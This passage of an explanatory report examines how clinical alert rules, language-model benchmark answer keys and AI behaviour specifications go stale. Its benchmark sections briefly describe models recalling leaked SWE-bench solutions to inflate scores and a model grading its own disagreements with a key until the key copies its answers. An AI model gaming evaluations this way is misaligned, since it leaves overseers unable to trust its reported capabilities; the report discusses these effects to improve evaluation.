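| Sound design, but an error in building the rule | 14 |
| Error in the design of the rule | 11 |
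| New code, concept or term not added to the rule | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Error in moving rules between systems, such as from testing to live use | 7 |
| Change in the values or units of the data | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Mismatch between the alert's text and its logic | 3 |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 |
| Change to a component that another rule also used | 1 |

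Of the 68 rules, 37 had been faulty from the day they went live. In one, an analyst had entered the wrong minimum age for chlamydia screening, so the alert appeared for girls who were too young. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a more recent launch failure, at an organisation with well-established procedures for reviewing alerts. The new alert fired 1,866 times in five days, users dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation removed it within ten days. These were mistakes in how the alerts were built, and better testing before launch might have caught many of them.

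The other 31 rules worked at first and failed later, but not all of them failed because they went stale. Some failed after software upgrades, outages or accidental edits. The two causes closest to staleness are new codes that nobody added to a rule and changes in the data's values or units. Together they account for 16 of the 68 failures, about a quarter.

A change of units can affect many rules at once. In one case, a record system switched from storing patients' weights in pounds to kilograms, and rules that used weight in calculations misfired. The new data would list a 154-pound adult as 70, which a rule written for pounds would treat as a child's weight.

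In 33 of the 68 failures, the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Another 14 alerts appeared at the right time with the wrong text or suggested action, and 3 slowed the record system down. Users discovered 37 of the failures. The number of launch faults is coincidentally also 37, but the two counts cover different sets of cases.

Most of the reports were voluntary, so these figures describe the failures that people knew about. Users were much more likely to notice and report an unwanted alert than a missing one. The true share of missed alarms is therefore probably higher than 18 in 68.

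Some evidence suggests that such failures are widespread. In their earlier study, Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one alert failure at their organisation, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. But the researchers recruited them through a professional mailing list, and people with failures to report may have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that Boston was not unusual in having these problems, but not how common they are.

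Zhao, Wang and Afra (2025), in *A two-phase framework leveraging user feedback and systemic validation*, monitored a commercial system at 14 Canadian hospitals and other acute care facilities for two years. They found that the malfunction rate was generally below 2% but rose while the facilities were installing or upgrading their record systems. A single rule can fail completely even when the overall rate is low. The amiodarone fault removed about eight alerts a day from a system that would normally produce about 381,000 in the few days that the faulty upgrade lasted.

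### Why missing alerts go unnoticed

A doctor who sees a suggestion to start aspirin for a patient already taking it knows something is wrong. If no alert appears, the doctor can't tell whether the rule is broken or the patient doesn't need anything. The doctors who most need a reminder to order a test are also the least likely to notice when it doesn't appear, because they haven't thought of the test themselves.

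One hospital in the 2018 collection used an outside service to check whether the scans doctors ordered were appropriate. A connection fault stopped the service's results from reaching the record system for four days, and the alert that relied on them went from more than 1,000 appearances a day to none. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out only because it had software monitoring the count.

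Extra alerts can go unnoticed too, because doctors who are used to dismissing alerts have little reason to investigate one more. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied alerts at the Mayo Clinic that interrupt a user's work. For the eight alerts that produced the most dismissals at a steady rate, users dismissed an average of 95%.

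Even when users notice a fault, the people who could fix it may not hear about it. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users in Boston often knew about failures that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly didn't know about.

### What alert counts can reveal

To notice that alerts are missing, someone has to know roughly how many to expect. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) tested whether past counts could provide this estimate at Oregon Health and Science University. The study covered 226 rules over five years, with a combined 8,300 months of use. A researcher looked at a graph of each rule's alerts and picked out 21 rules with suspicious changes. The team confirmed that 4 of these were malfunctions, found legitimate reasons for the changes in 8, and could not explain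 the other 9.

One of the confirmed failures involved enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital had created a dummy entry for it in the list of drugs doctors could order. Choosing the dummy triggered an alert that directed the doctor to a required set of orders. During routine maintenance in 2015, the real drug replaced the dummy in a new version of the list. Doctors then selected the real drug, which the rule didn't cover, and alerts fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10.

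Another alert reminded staff in a blood cancer clinic to record patients' heights, which are needed to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped after March 2014 because the department named in the rule was no longer active in the software, even though patients still needed the right dose. Departments in the record system are mainly units for scheduling and billing, so one can disappear without any visible change in the clinic.

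The remaining two failures were not due to staleness. The hospital switched off a flu vaccination alert after each flu season, and in two years nobody switched it back on because the analyst responsible was on leave. An alert about antiplatelet drugs appeared about 200 times a month until someone edited its list of medicines, and then it appeared at least twice as often. The edit added medicines that should have suppressed the alert, and nobody could explain why it appeared more often instead.

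Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four failures before the study, including the one that doubled the number of alerts. At the rate Kassakian and colleagues found, a hospital with 200 rules would have about one malfunction a year. If all nine unexplained changes were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four. Both figures leave out rules that were faulty from launch, because a rule that has always been wrong may produce a steady number of alerts.

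Some of the unexplained changes were already several years old, and the record system had overwritten earlier versions of the rules when analysts edited them. Kassakian and colleagues thought the anomalies would have been much easier to explain if someone had spotted them soon after they occurred.

#### Automating the search

Having an expert look at every graph takes time, so the team also tried control charts, a statistical method for distinguishing unusual counts from ordinary variation. The charts are based on the assumption that a count's standard deviation is about the square root of its average, so an alert that averages 100 appearances a month would have a standard deviation of about 10. The chart flags any month more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 70 or above 130. It also flags smaller but persistent changes, such as eight counts in a row on the same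 side of the average.

Monitoring alert counts this way works better for common alerts than for rare ones. The amiodarone alert should have appeared about 850 times a month, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 and limits roughly 88 alerts above and below the average. A shortfall of 29%, or about 250 alerts, would be well outside those limits if the average came from months before the fault. An alert that averages 10 appearances a month has a lower limit of about 0.5, so it could fall to one appearance a month without crossing that limit.

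The charts could be used for only 154 of the 226 rules because the others lacked a stable period long enough for comparison. They flagged 62 of those rules, including 18 of the 19 in which the researcher had found suspicious changes. Only 29% of the flags matched the researcher's judgement, and many of the changes the researcher had found were not malfunctions. The flagged rules included three of the four confirmed failures. A hospital using this method would need staff to check many false leads.

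*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarises a comparison of six statistical methods, all of which detected known malfunctions in alert systems. Finding unknown malfunctions is harder, and someone still has to establish whether a malfunction caused each unusual count.

#### When the hospital's policy changes

An alert's count can change sharply even when the software is working as its developers intended. Al Wahsh and colleagues screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts used at the Mayo Clinic between January and June 2023. Eleven accounted for nearly half of all dismissals, and the counts for three of these had risen sharply. One of the three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection.

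Dismissals of this alert surged in April 2023, mostly at one location. A technical group found no error in the rule's logic and no change to the rule during the study. But around the time of the surge, Mayo had gone from requiring COVID-19 masks for everyone to requiring them only around high-risk patients.

The surge had other likely causes besides the policy. Mayo had originally designed the alert for infection-control staff and later extended it to nurses and doctors. At the location with the surge, many bedside nurses were new and felt that monitoring isolation precautions was not their job. The study can't separate these influences, but the researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting their work.

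The team found the problem through graphs of alert counts, and inspecting the rule's code would not have revealed it. But the counts included only alerts that users dismissed, so a rule that had stopped producing alerts would have added nothing to them.

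## How outdated answer keys misjudge language models

A hospital can spot a broken alert because the number of alerts changes. Researchers who use an answer key see only a score, so they can't tell whether a low score comes from a weaker model or an outdated key. To find out how often this happens, Jiang and colleagues compared the keys of five popular tests with the facts as of July 2025.

### Three measures of an ageing key

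The five tests have almost 26,000 questions between them, and most of the answers will never change. The researchers used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. A search program looked for the current answer to each one on Wikipedia and the wider web. The researchers then put these questions to eight language models and had a language model judge whether any two answers stated the same fact.

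Each time-sensitive question then had three answers: the one stored in the key (k), the current one from the search (c) and the model's own (m). For N such questions, the three measures are:

dataset drift score = (number of questions where k ≠ c) / N

evaluation misleading rate = (number where m = c but m ≠ k) / N

temporal alignment gap = (number where m = c, minus number where m = k) / N

For example, an answer key may list China as the most populated country when the current answer is India. This question adds one to the drift score's count whatever the model answers. If the model answers "India", the question also adds one to the counts for the misleading rate and the gap. If the model answers "China", it adds nothing to the misleading rate's count and subtracts one from the gap's. An answer of "Brazil" doesn't change the count for either the misleading rate or the gap.

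| Test | Year | Share of questions that are time-sensitive | Drift score | Misleading rate across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 11–22% |

By these figures, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers were out of date. GPT-4o-mini gave the most current answers and had the highest misleading rate on four of the five tests. A model that gives more current answers can lose more marks to a stale key, because the key can mark those answers wrong.

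### How far to trust the figures

Two of the drift scores are probably wrong, because they conflict with other results in the same study. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. The key disagreed with that answer on 17.1% of the questions and matched it on 60.7%, so it must have been up to date on those. At most 39% of the key's answers can therefore be stale, but the drift score is 64%. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so when the key is stale, any answer matches either the key or the current fact but not both. Adding up these cases gives a drift score of 26–30% for each of the eight models.

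The published share of outdated answers for Natural Questions, 24%, looks too low. On 35% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini's answer matched either the key or the current fact but not both, so the key should be outdated on at least 35% of them. The model that judged the matches was about 97% accurate, so its mistakes could explain some of this discrepancy, but hardly the one on BoolQ. Both doubtful drift scores also match another model's accuracy on the same two tests to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The other three drift scores range from 28% to 37%.

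The search for current answers also made mistakes. People checked 105 of its results and found about 90% accurate. A wrong result usually makes a sound key look stale, which inflates the drift score. But the search program was also instructed to accept evidence that was not the most recent, and to reject it as outdated only if it was more than a decade old. Some of the "current" answers may therefore have been stale, and a stale answer that agrees with a stale key hides the drift.

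The measures also cover only time-sensitive questions, so they make the tests as a whole look worse than they are. On TriviaQA, 37% of the 2% of questions that are time-sensitive is less than 1% of the entire test. On TruthfulQA, the equivalent share is about 7%. Stale answers in the key lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall score by 0.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. The TriviaQA loss hardly matters, but the TruthfulQA loss could easily change which of two similar models scores higher.

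Jiang and colleagues published the study in March 2026, but the newest models they tested date from September 2024. Most of the models tested were small, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Stronger models probably know more of the current answers, so they would be wrongly marked down more often under the same keys. The drift score is the upper limit on how often this can happen, because it can't happen on a question where the key is still right.

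A test's release date is a poor indicator of how stale the test is. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA came out five years apart but have nearly the same drift score.

### Who is at fault in a disagreement

When a model's answer differs from the key, most people assume that the model is wrong, but how often they are right depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 8% of the stored answers are stale while the rest are correct. A model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, whether or not the stored answer is stale.

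The model correctly answers 95% of the 80 questions with stale answers in the key, so 76 of its correct answers are marked wrong. It also gets 5% of the other 920 questions wrong, which adds 46 real errors. On the other four questions with stale answers, both the key and the model are wrong, and the model is marked correct only if it gives the same outdated answer. Its measured score is therefore between 87.4% and 87.8%, although its true accuracy is 95%. Excluding those four questions, stale answers in the key cause about 62% of the disagreements.

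If a weaker model is right 80% of the time on the same test, the key causes 64 disagreements and the model causes 184, so the key accounts for only about a quarter of them.

| Model's true accuracy | Disagreements that are the key's fault | Disagreements that are the model's fault | Key's share | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 184 | 26% | 74–75% |
| 90% | 72 | 92 | 44% | 83–84% |
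| 95% | 76 | 46 | 62% | 87–88% |
| 99% | 79 | 9 | 90% | 91% |

If s is the stale share of the key and a is the model's accuracy, the share of disagreements caused by stale answers is sa / (sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)). It reaches one half when the model's error rate equals the stale share, here at an accuracy of 92%. The number of stale answers is the same in every row of the table, so this share rises only because the model makes fewer mistakes. A team that checked disagreements in 2023, found that the model was nearly always wrong and stopped checking would have been right at the time, but might be badly misled by the same key today.

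There is now some direct evidence that other kinds of faulty key have the same effect. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave twelve models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, but the key had a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remained unresolved.

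Few such errors may be due to age, though. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a medical test in which a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the keys and a second reviewer re-examined every complaint. Among the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, the second reviewer upheld 60 complaints. Thirty-nine were about ambiguous or flawed questions, 15 about a second answer that was just as defensible, 4 about keys that were simply wrong, and only 2 about outdated keys. Exam questions tend to cover settled knowledge, so a test of current treatment guidelines would probably have more outdated keys.

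When a faulty key marks the same share of every model's correct answers wrong, scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The medical audit fits this quite well. Removing all 125 questions with surviving complaints raised each of the twelve models' accuracy by two to three percentage points, and changed their order only by separating two that had been tied. A company choosing between these models would have lost little by using the faulty key. A regulator that required a score of 90% would have had a bigger problem, because meeting a fixed threshold depends on the score itself, not the ranking.

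The calculation assumes that a model is as likely to be right on a question with a stale answer key as on any other. This is often false, because the change that made the key stale may have happened after the model's training data was collected.

### When the model and the key are out of date together

Suppose the model is still right 95% of the time, but it gives the old answer to 32 of the 80 questions with stale keys and is right on the other 48. It must then be right on 902 of the remaining 920 questions. The measured score is now 93.4%, which is closer to the true accuracy than before but less trustworthy, because 32 of the passes are for wrong answers. The key also looks more accurate, because the number of disagreements has fallen from about 122 to 66.

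Jiang and colleagues didn't report how often models gained a mark for an outdated answer, but it follows from their measures. The misleading rate is the share of time-sensitive questions on which a model lost a mark for a current answer. The temporal alignment gap is that rate minus the share on which the model gained a mark for an outdated answer, so subtracting the gap from the misleading rate gives that share. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini lost marks on 24% of the time-sensitive questions and gained them on 11%, so stale keys lowered its score. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B lost marks on 8% and gained them on 20%, so stale keys raised its score. These opposite effects could distort a ranking.

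#### Why a learned model goes stale too

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, and what it has learned stays fixed until its developers train it again. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about points on which a new medical guideline differs from an older one by the same organisation. Models were less accurate on newer guidelines, and the decline was fairly steady instead of a sudden drop at the end of the training data. A likely reason is that old advice has had more time to spread through articles, websites and later studies, so it appears more often in the training data.

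Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, similarly found that the public training data of OLMo 2 mentioned older Cochrane reviews more often than newer ones. They also examined 1,535 medical questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and found that the verdict had changed on 512. One was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for better studies, but by 2019 the evidence supported a benefit, though perhaps a small one. Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32–41% of the 512 questions.

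Those percentages are less damning than they seem. There were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), so a model that guessed at random would pick the outdated one about a third of the time. The models also did poorly when the researchers scored them against the old verdicts. Much of what the study measured may therefore be ignorance of the reviews' conclusions rather than memory of old ones.

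Guan and colleagues offer better evidence, because their questions distinguish outdated answers from ordinary mistakes. Each question offered the current guideline's advice, the old guideline's advice, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the outdated advice 15% of the time, and one of the two wrong answers only 3% of the time. A model that was guessing would have chosen the wrong answers, taken together, twice as often as the outdated one. The outdated option had an advantage, since it was once official advice and the researchers had a language model write the wrong answers. Even so, it seems that when a strong model gets changing advice wrong, it often gives the old advice, which an answer key of about the same age would count as correct.

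Models newer than GPT-5 may do better, but they will also have gaps, because guidelines keep changing after any model's training ends.

#### Searching doesn't fully solve the problem

Many AI systems now look things up before they answer, which should help, but the web and most document collections keep old pages alongside new ones. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how an old page affects an answer, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. In one example, the basketball player Russell Westbrook had moved from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets.

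When Llama 3.1 70B received one passage with the current answer and one irrelevant passage, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one, its accuracy fell to 83%, and the share of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4% to 10%. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, fell from 80% to 56%. Every prompt included the correct answer, the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

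The best order for the passages depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newest passage first (90% against 75%), while Qwen did better with it last (70% against 42%). Making the search engine favour recent pages helped only partly. An outdated document still appeared in the top five results for about half of the questions, and the current document appeared for 70% of all questions, down from 87%.

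*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested models on facts such as who leads a country or a company. An outdated passage lowered the scores of five models by 18% on average. Scores fell further, by 48%, when the question was about the past and the passage was about the present. For example, a model asked who was president of the United States in July 2007 might read about the 2024 election and answer "Donald Trump". This matters when a model is used to judge old records, because the right answer is the one that was right at the time.

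These models are all old, and current ones may handle conflicting dates better. The risk for a written key is that a model, the people who wrote the key and the program that checks it may all have relied on the same outdated page.

### When developers train on a stale key

Developers use answer keys to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. If answers earn the reward by matching the key, a stale entry rewards the outdated answer.

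Suppose an outdated answer key lists China as the most populous country, and a model answers the question eight times, saying "India" seven times and "China" once. In one common method, the training program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, then compares each reward with the group's average, here 1/8. The reward for "China" is 7/8 above the average and the reward for each "India" is 1/8 below it, so training makes "China" more likely and "India" less likely, even though "India" is correct and was already the model's usual answer.

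If all eight answers had been "India", every reward would have been 0. No reward would have differed from the average, so the model would have learned nothing from the question. With this method, a stale entry does harm only where the model still sometimes gives the old answer. But training the model to copy the stored answers directly makes "China" more likely whatever the model would have said.

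In the 1,000-question example, a perfect model scores 92% before training because 80 of the stored answers are stale. If training on that key succeeded completely, the model's score would rise to 100%, while its true accuracy would fall to 92%. The developers would see an eight-point improvement. They could detect the drop in accuracy by testing the model with a separate key, but only if that key was more up to date.

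The effect might also spread beyond the questions in the key. A model repeatedly rewarded for old answers could learn to prefer older sources in general, or it could just memorise the 80 answers. The balance between the two probably depends on how many entries are stale and whether they have anything in common.

### SWE-bench Verified had different faults

People sometimes say a test has "aged" when it has stopped being useful, even if none of its answers is out of date. SWE-bench Verified is the best-known recent case. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a fault and the code from before anyone fixed it, and has to repair the fault. The repair counts as correct if the code passes all of a set of hidden tests, which take the place of a stored answer.

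OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier collection and removed the ones that looked unfair. Three people checked each problem. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

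First, many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests called a new function named "get_annotation", so a working repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

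The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 struggled with, where one would expect more faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the error rate. The audit also illustrates the disagreement calculation. As models improved, faulty tests made up more of the remaining failures, and progress on the benchmark slowed to six percentage points in six months.

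OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the problems and solutions in their training data, since both are public. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its exact fix when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled fixes. Such recall raises scores without any improvement in skill, while overly strict tests lower them, so nobody can tell from a score alone how much each has affected it.

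The over-strict tests were too strict from the day someone chose them, and the leaked solutions were still correct, so neither fault is staleness. The test set is well protected against going stale because each problem comes with a fixed copy of the code, and the right repair for that copy doesn't change. It does age a little in other ways. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers, in some cases because they need software versions that no longer work together.

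Correcting the key fixes a stale answer, but a leaked problem needs to be replaced with one that models haven't seen. These fixes can conflict, because publishing a corrected key makes it easier for the answers to end up in training data.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, examined the opposite fault, in which tests accept poor work. It asked four maintainers of three of the software projects to review repairs that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. Loosening the tests to accept every correct repair could also let more poor ones pass.

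Replacing the test didn't solve the problem either. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of tasks from the company Scale AI. In July OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), which estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

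### Settling a disagreement

The easiest way to look for faults in an answer key is to check the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for several statistics exams, comparing the key with the original exam materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found and corrected two wrong answers in the key to one exam of 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions it checked were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question.

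Looking for answer keys that every model opposes misses many errors. In Yue and Vance's study, an earlier expert review had already corrected 85 of the keys, but the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of those. According to EconoTimes, this method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. It can't find any error that the models share with the key, because there is no disagreement to check.

The only way to find shared errors is to check some of the passes as well. In the example where 32 of 934 passes were for outdated answers, a random sample of 100 passes would contain at least one of the 32 about 97% of the time. Sampling only from time-sensitive questions would find them faster. The medical audit in *From Small to Large* included 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly according to the answer key, and mixed them with the disputed ones so that the auditor couldn't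 tell which was which.

The auditor in that study also didn't see any model's answer. It worked out its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, checked all 136 complaints and rejected 11. These precautions are sensible, and a human team could use them too. The reviewer also needs a dated source to tell whether the key was wrong from the start or went stale later.

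Some model answers differ from the key only in format or units. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which a panel of four models was unanimous and apparently wrong. In two cases the panel had the right answer in a different form, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". In another, all four gave an energy per mole where the key had the same quantity per gram.

#### Why other models make poor judges

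A vote among models on whether the key is right counts for less than it seems to, because models make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question about an image wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13–22% of the models' unanimous answers on three medical tests were wrong according to the key, although the key itself may have been wrong in some of those cases.

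Letting the models discuss the question first makes this worse. In one experiment in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), consultation raised the share of unanimous votes from 72% to 95%, but the accuracy of the unanimous answers fell from 80% to 73%.

Evidence helps more than argument. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that when models were asked again and given documents that contradicted the agreed answer, they changed 14–27% of wrong answers and only 3–6% of correct ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of 746 agreed answers. A model can therefore help find and sort evidence about a disputed entry, but most of the wrong answers stayed the same even with contradicting documents, so a person should still read the source before changing the key.

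Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a ranking of coding models without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked problems and a second score on a cleaner set of questions. The same record would suit a factual test if it also gave the date someone last checked each answer. It would also show who decided each dispute.

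That matters most when the judge is the model under test. Suppose the model with 95% accuracy reviews its disagreements with the 1,000-question key and judges itself right every time, and the maintainers change the key to match. They correct 76 stale answers but also replace 46 good answers with wrong ones, so the number of wrong answers in the key falls from 80 to 50. If they did the same with the 80% model, the number would rise to 200.

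In both cases the key has become a copy of the model's answers, so the model scores 100%. The maintainers can no longer use the key to find that model's mistakes, and a better model would lose marks for each one it corrected.

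## Written rules for how AI models should behave

A behaviour specification is the document in which a developer sets out how its AI model should act. It mostly records what the developer wants, so its clauses go stale when the company's products, models or aims change and nobody edits the text. Outsiders can look up the right answer to a factual question when the fact changes, but to spot a stale clause they depend on what the company publishes about its own changes.

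The best-known written rules for how AI models should behave are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Microsoft published a similar document in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). There was little independent advice on writing such documents before *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), which gives some and lists eight open problems.

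### How the two documents work

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it should help employees, users, researchers and policymakers debate and decide how the models should behave. The Spec centres on a "chain of command", which gives each policy and instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can't override the rules at the top, such as those against helping someone make a bomb. Most other policies are defaults. For example, the model shouldn't normally insult people, but it generally should if users ask it to roast them.

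Some defaults are easier to change than others. The model can infer a preferred tone from hints, but it should stay objective unless someone explicitly asks for a particular point of view. For difficult cases, the document pairs a good reply with a bad one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model provides the plan in the good reply, but in the bad reply it starts by asking the user to address the ethics.

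Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe an 84-page document in which Anthropic discusses with Claude the reasons for the values it sets out. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons.

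OpenAI tries to keep details of how it builds its models, such as internal data formats, out of the Model Spec, because these can change even if the desired behaviour stays the same. The builders of QMR protected their disease profiles in much the same way, by keeping them separate from the program that used them.

### The dated versions

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record four of the updates since then, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the reorganisation of 29 October 2026.

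| Date | Main additions | Other changes | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Principles for agents, which carry out tasks for users | A new top level of authority, "Root", above "System" | Models were moving beyond chat |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania, and on respecting users' real-world relationships | Clearer rules on when a model may follow instructions it finds in a tool's output | Users' well-being |
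| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Minor edits | Teenagers need clearer boundaries and more support |
| 18 August 2026 | A section on being clear about capabilities and limits | Removal of guidance for models that predate reasoning | The guidance was outdated |
| 29 October 2026 | Guidance on context, human agency and social norms | Five values as the new structure, and the end of most detailed style guidance | Models need judgement where their instructions run out |

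Anthropic has issued new versions much less often. It published its first constitution in May 2023 and a replacement in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The first was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026). Claude struggled to apply these principles to situations they didn't cover, so the new document explains why Anthropic wants each kind of behaviour.

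Anthropic used Claude's new constitution in training before publishing it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its own values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training. For about two months, therefore, anyone who checked Opus 4.5 against the published constitution was using an older text than the one Anthropic had trained it with.

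OpenAI usually aims to write the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models, but two cases suggest that it can also lag behind them. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to better recognise signs of mental and emotional distress, and added the new guidance on delusion and mania to the Model Spec on 27 October. It added the principles for agents about two months after launching ChatGPT agent.

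### What the change logs can measure

The five updates in the table span 412 days, with gaps of 45, 52, 243 and 72 days. On average, OpenAI published an update about every three and a half months. It may have made updates more often, because it told readers in February 2025 not to expect a blog post about every update.

A document's edit rate is the share of its entries that change in a period, which is different from how often it has a new version. Guo and Wolfe divided the Model Spec into 225 clauses for their tests, which gives a possible count of entries. The release notes don't give the number of edits. The note for August 2026 lists four main changes and mentions some smaller ones. If each main change affected one clause, OpenAI edited just under 2% of the document that month, or nearly 18% if each affected ten.

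A line-by-line comparison of two versions would measure change better, but it could still mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". That substitution would count as an edit in many clauses without changing what any of them required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found a lot of moving and rewording, but judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions hadn't changed.

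A small edit can matter more than a long one. OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. The principle asks the model to prefer reversible actions and warn people about irreversible ones. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, so the principle now has less authority, though its wording is the same. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites Claude Opus's assessment that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do.

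#### Which edits removed stale text

The clearest case is the guidance OpenAI deleted in August 2026, which applied to models that came out before reasoning models. As an example of such guidance, OpenAI had noted in March that the Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard questions that involve calculation. The aim is still a correct answer, but newer models no longer need the advice because they learn to show their work during training.

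Even then, the guidance wasn't outdated for everyone. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to outside developers. A developer still using that model in August might have had good reason to keep the old advice. A behaviour document can be stale for one model and current for another, so an overseer needs to know which model each version was meant for.

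OpenAI seems to have retired the style guidance because its aims changed. The February 2025 Model Spec had one section on a warm and helpful conversational manner and another on formatting, including the use of bullet points and code snippets. OpenAI now wants style to adapt to each person's preferences. Nothing suggests that the old advice had become inaccurate over time, as a population figure does.

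Mowshowitz disputes that all of the deleted material was about style. Two of the deleted sections told the model to love humanity and to be curious, and he thinks OpenAI should have given them more authority instead. If he is right, the official reason for the edit is as unreliable as some of the withdrawal reasons in SNOMED CT, and anyone who counted stale clauses from the change log would mistake a disagreement about values for staleness.

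### When developers train the text into the model

A developer can edit a document in a minute, but a model that learned the old version will keep following it until more training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, describe one way in which OpenAI has trained policies into its models:

1. Give a model a user's request together with the relevant policy, and have it reason about the policy before it answers.
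2. Have a second model, which can also read the policy, score the results, and keep the good ones.
3. Take the policy text out of the requests, and train the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. It learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
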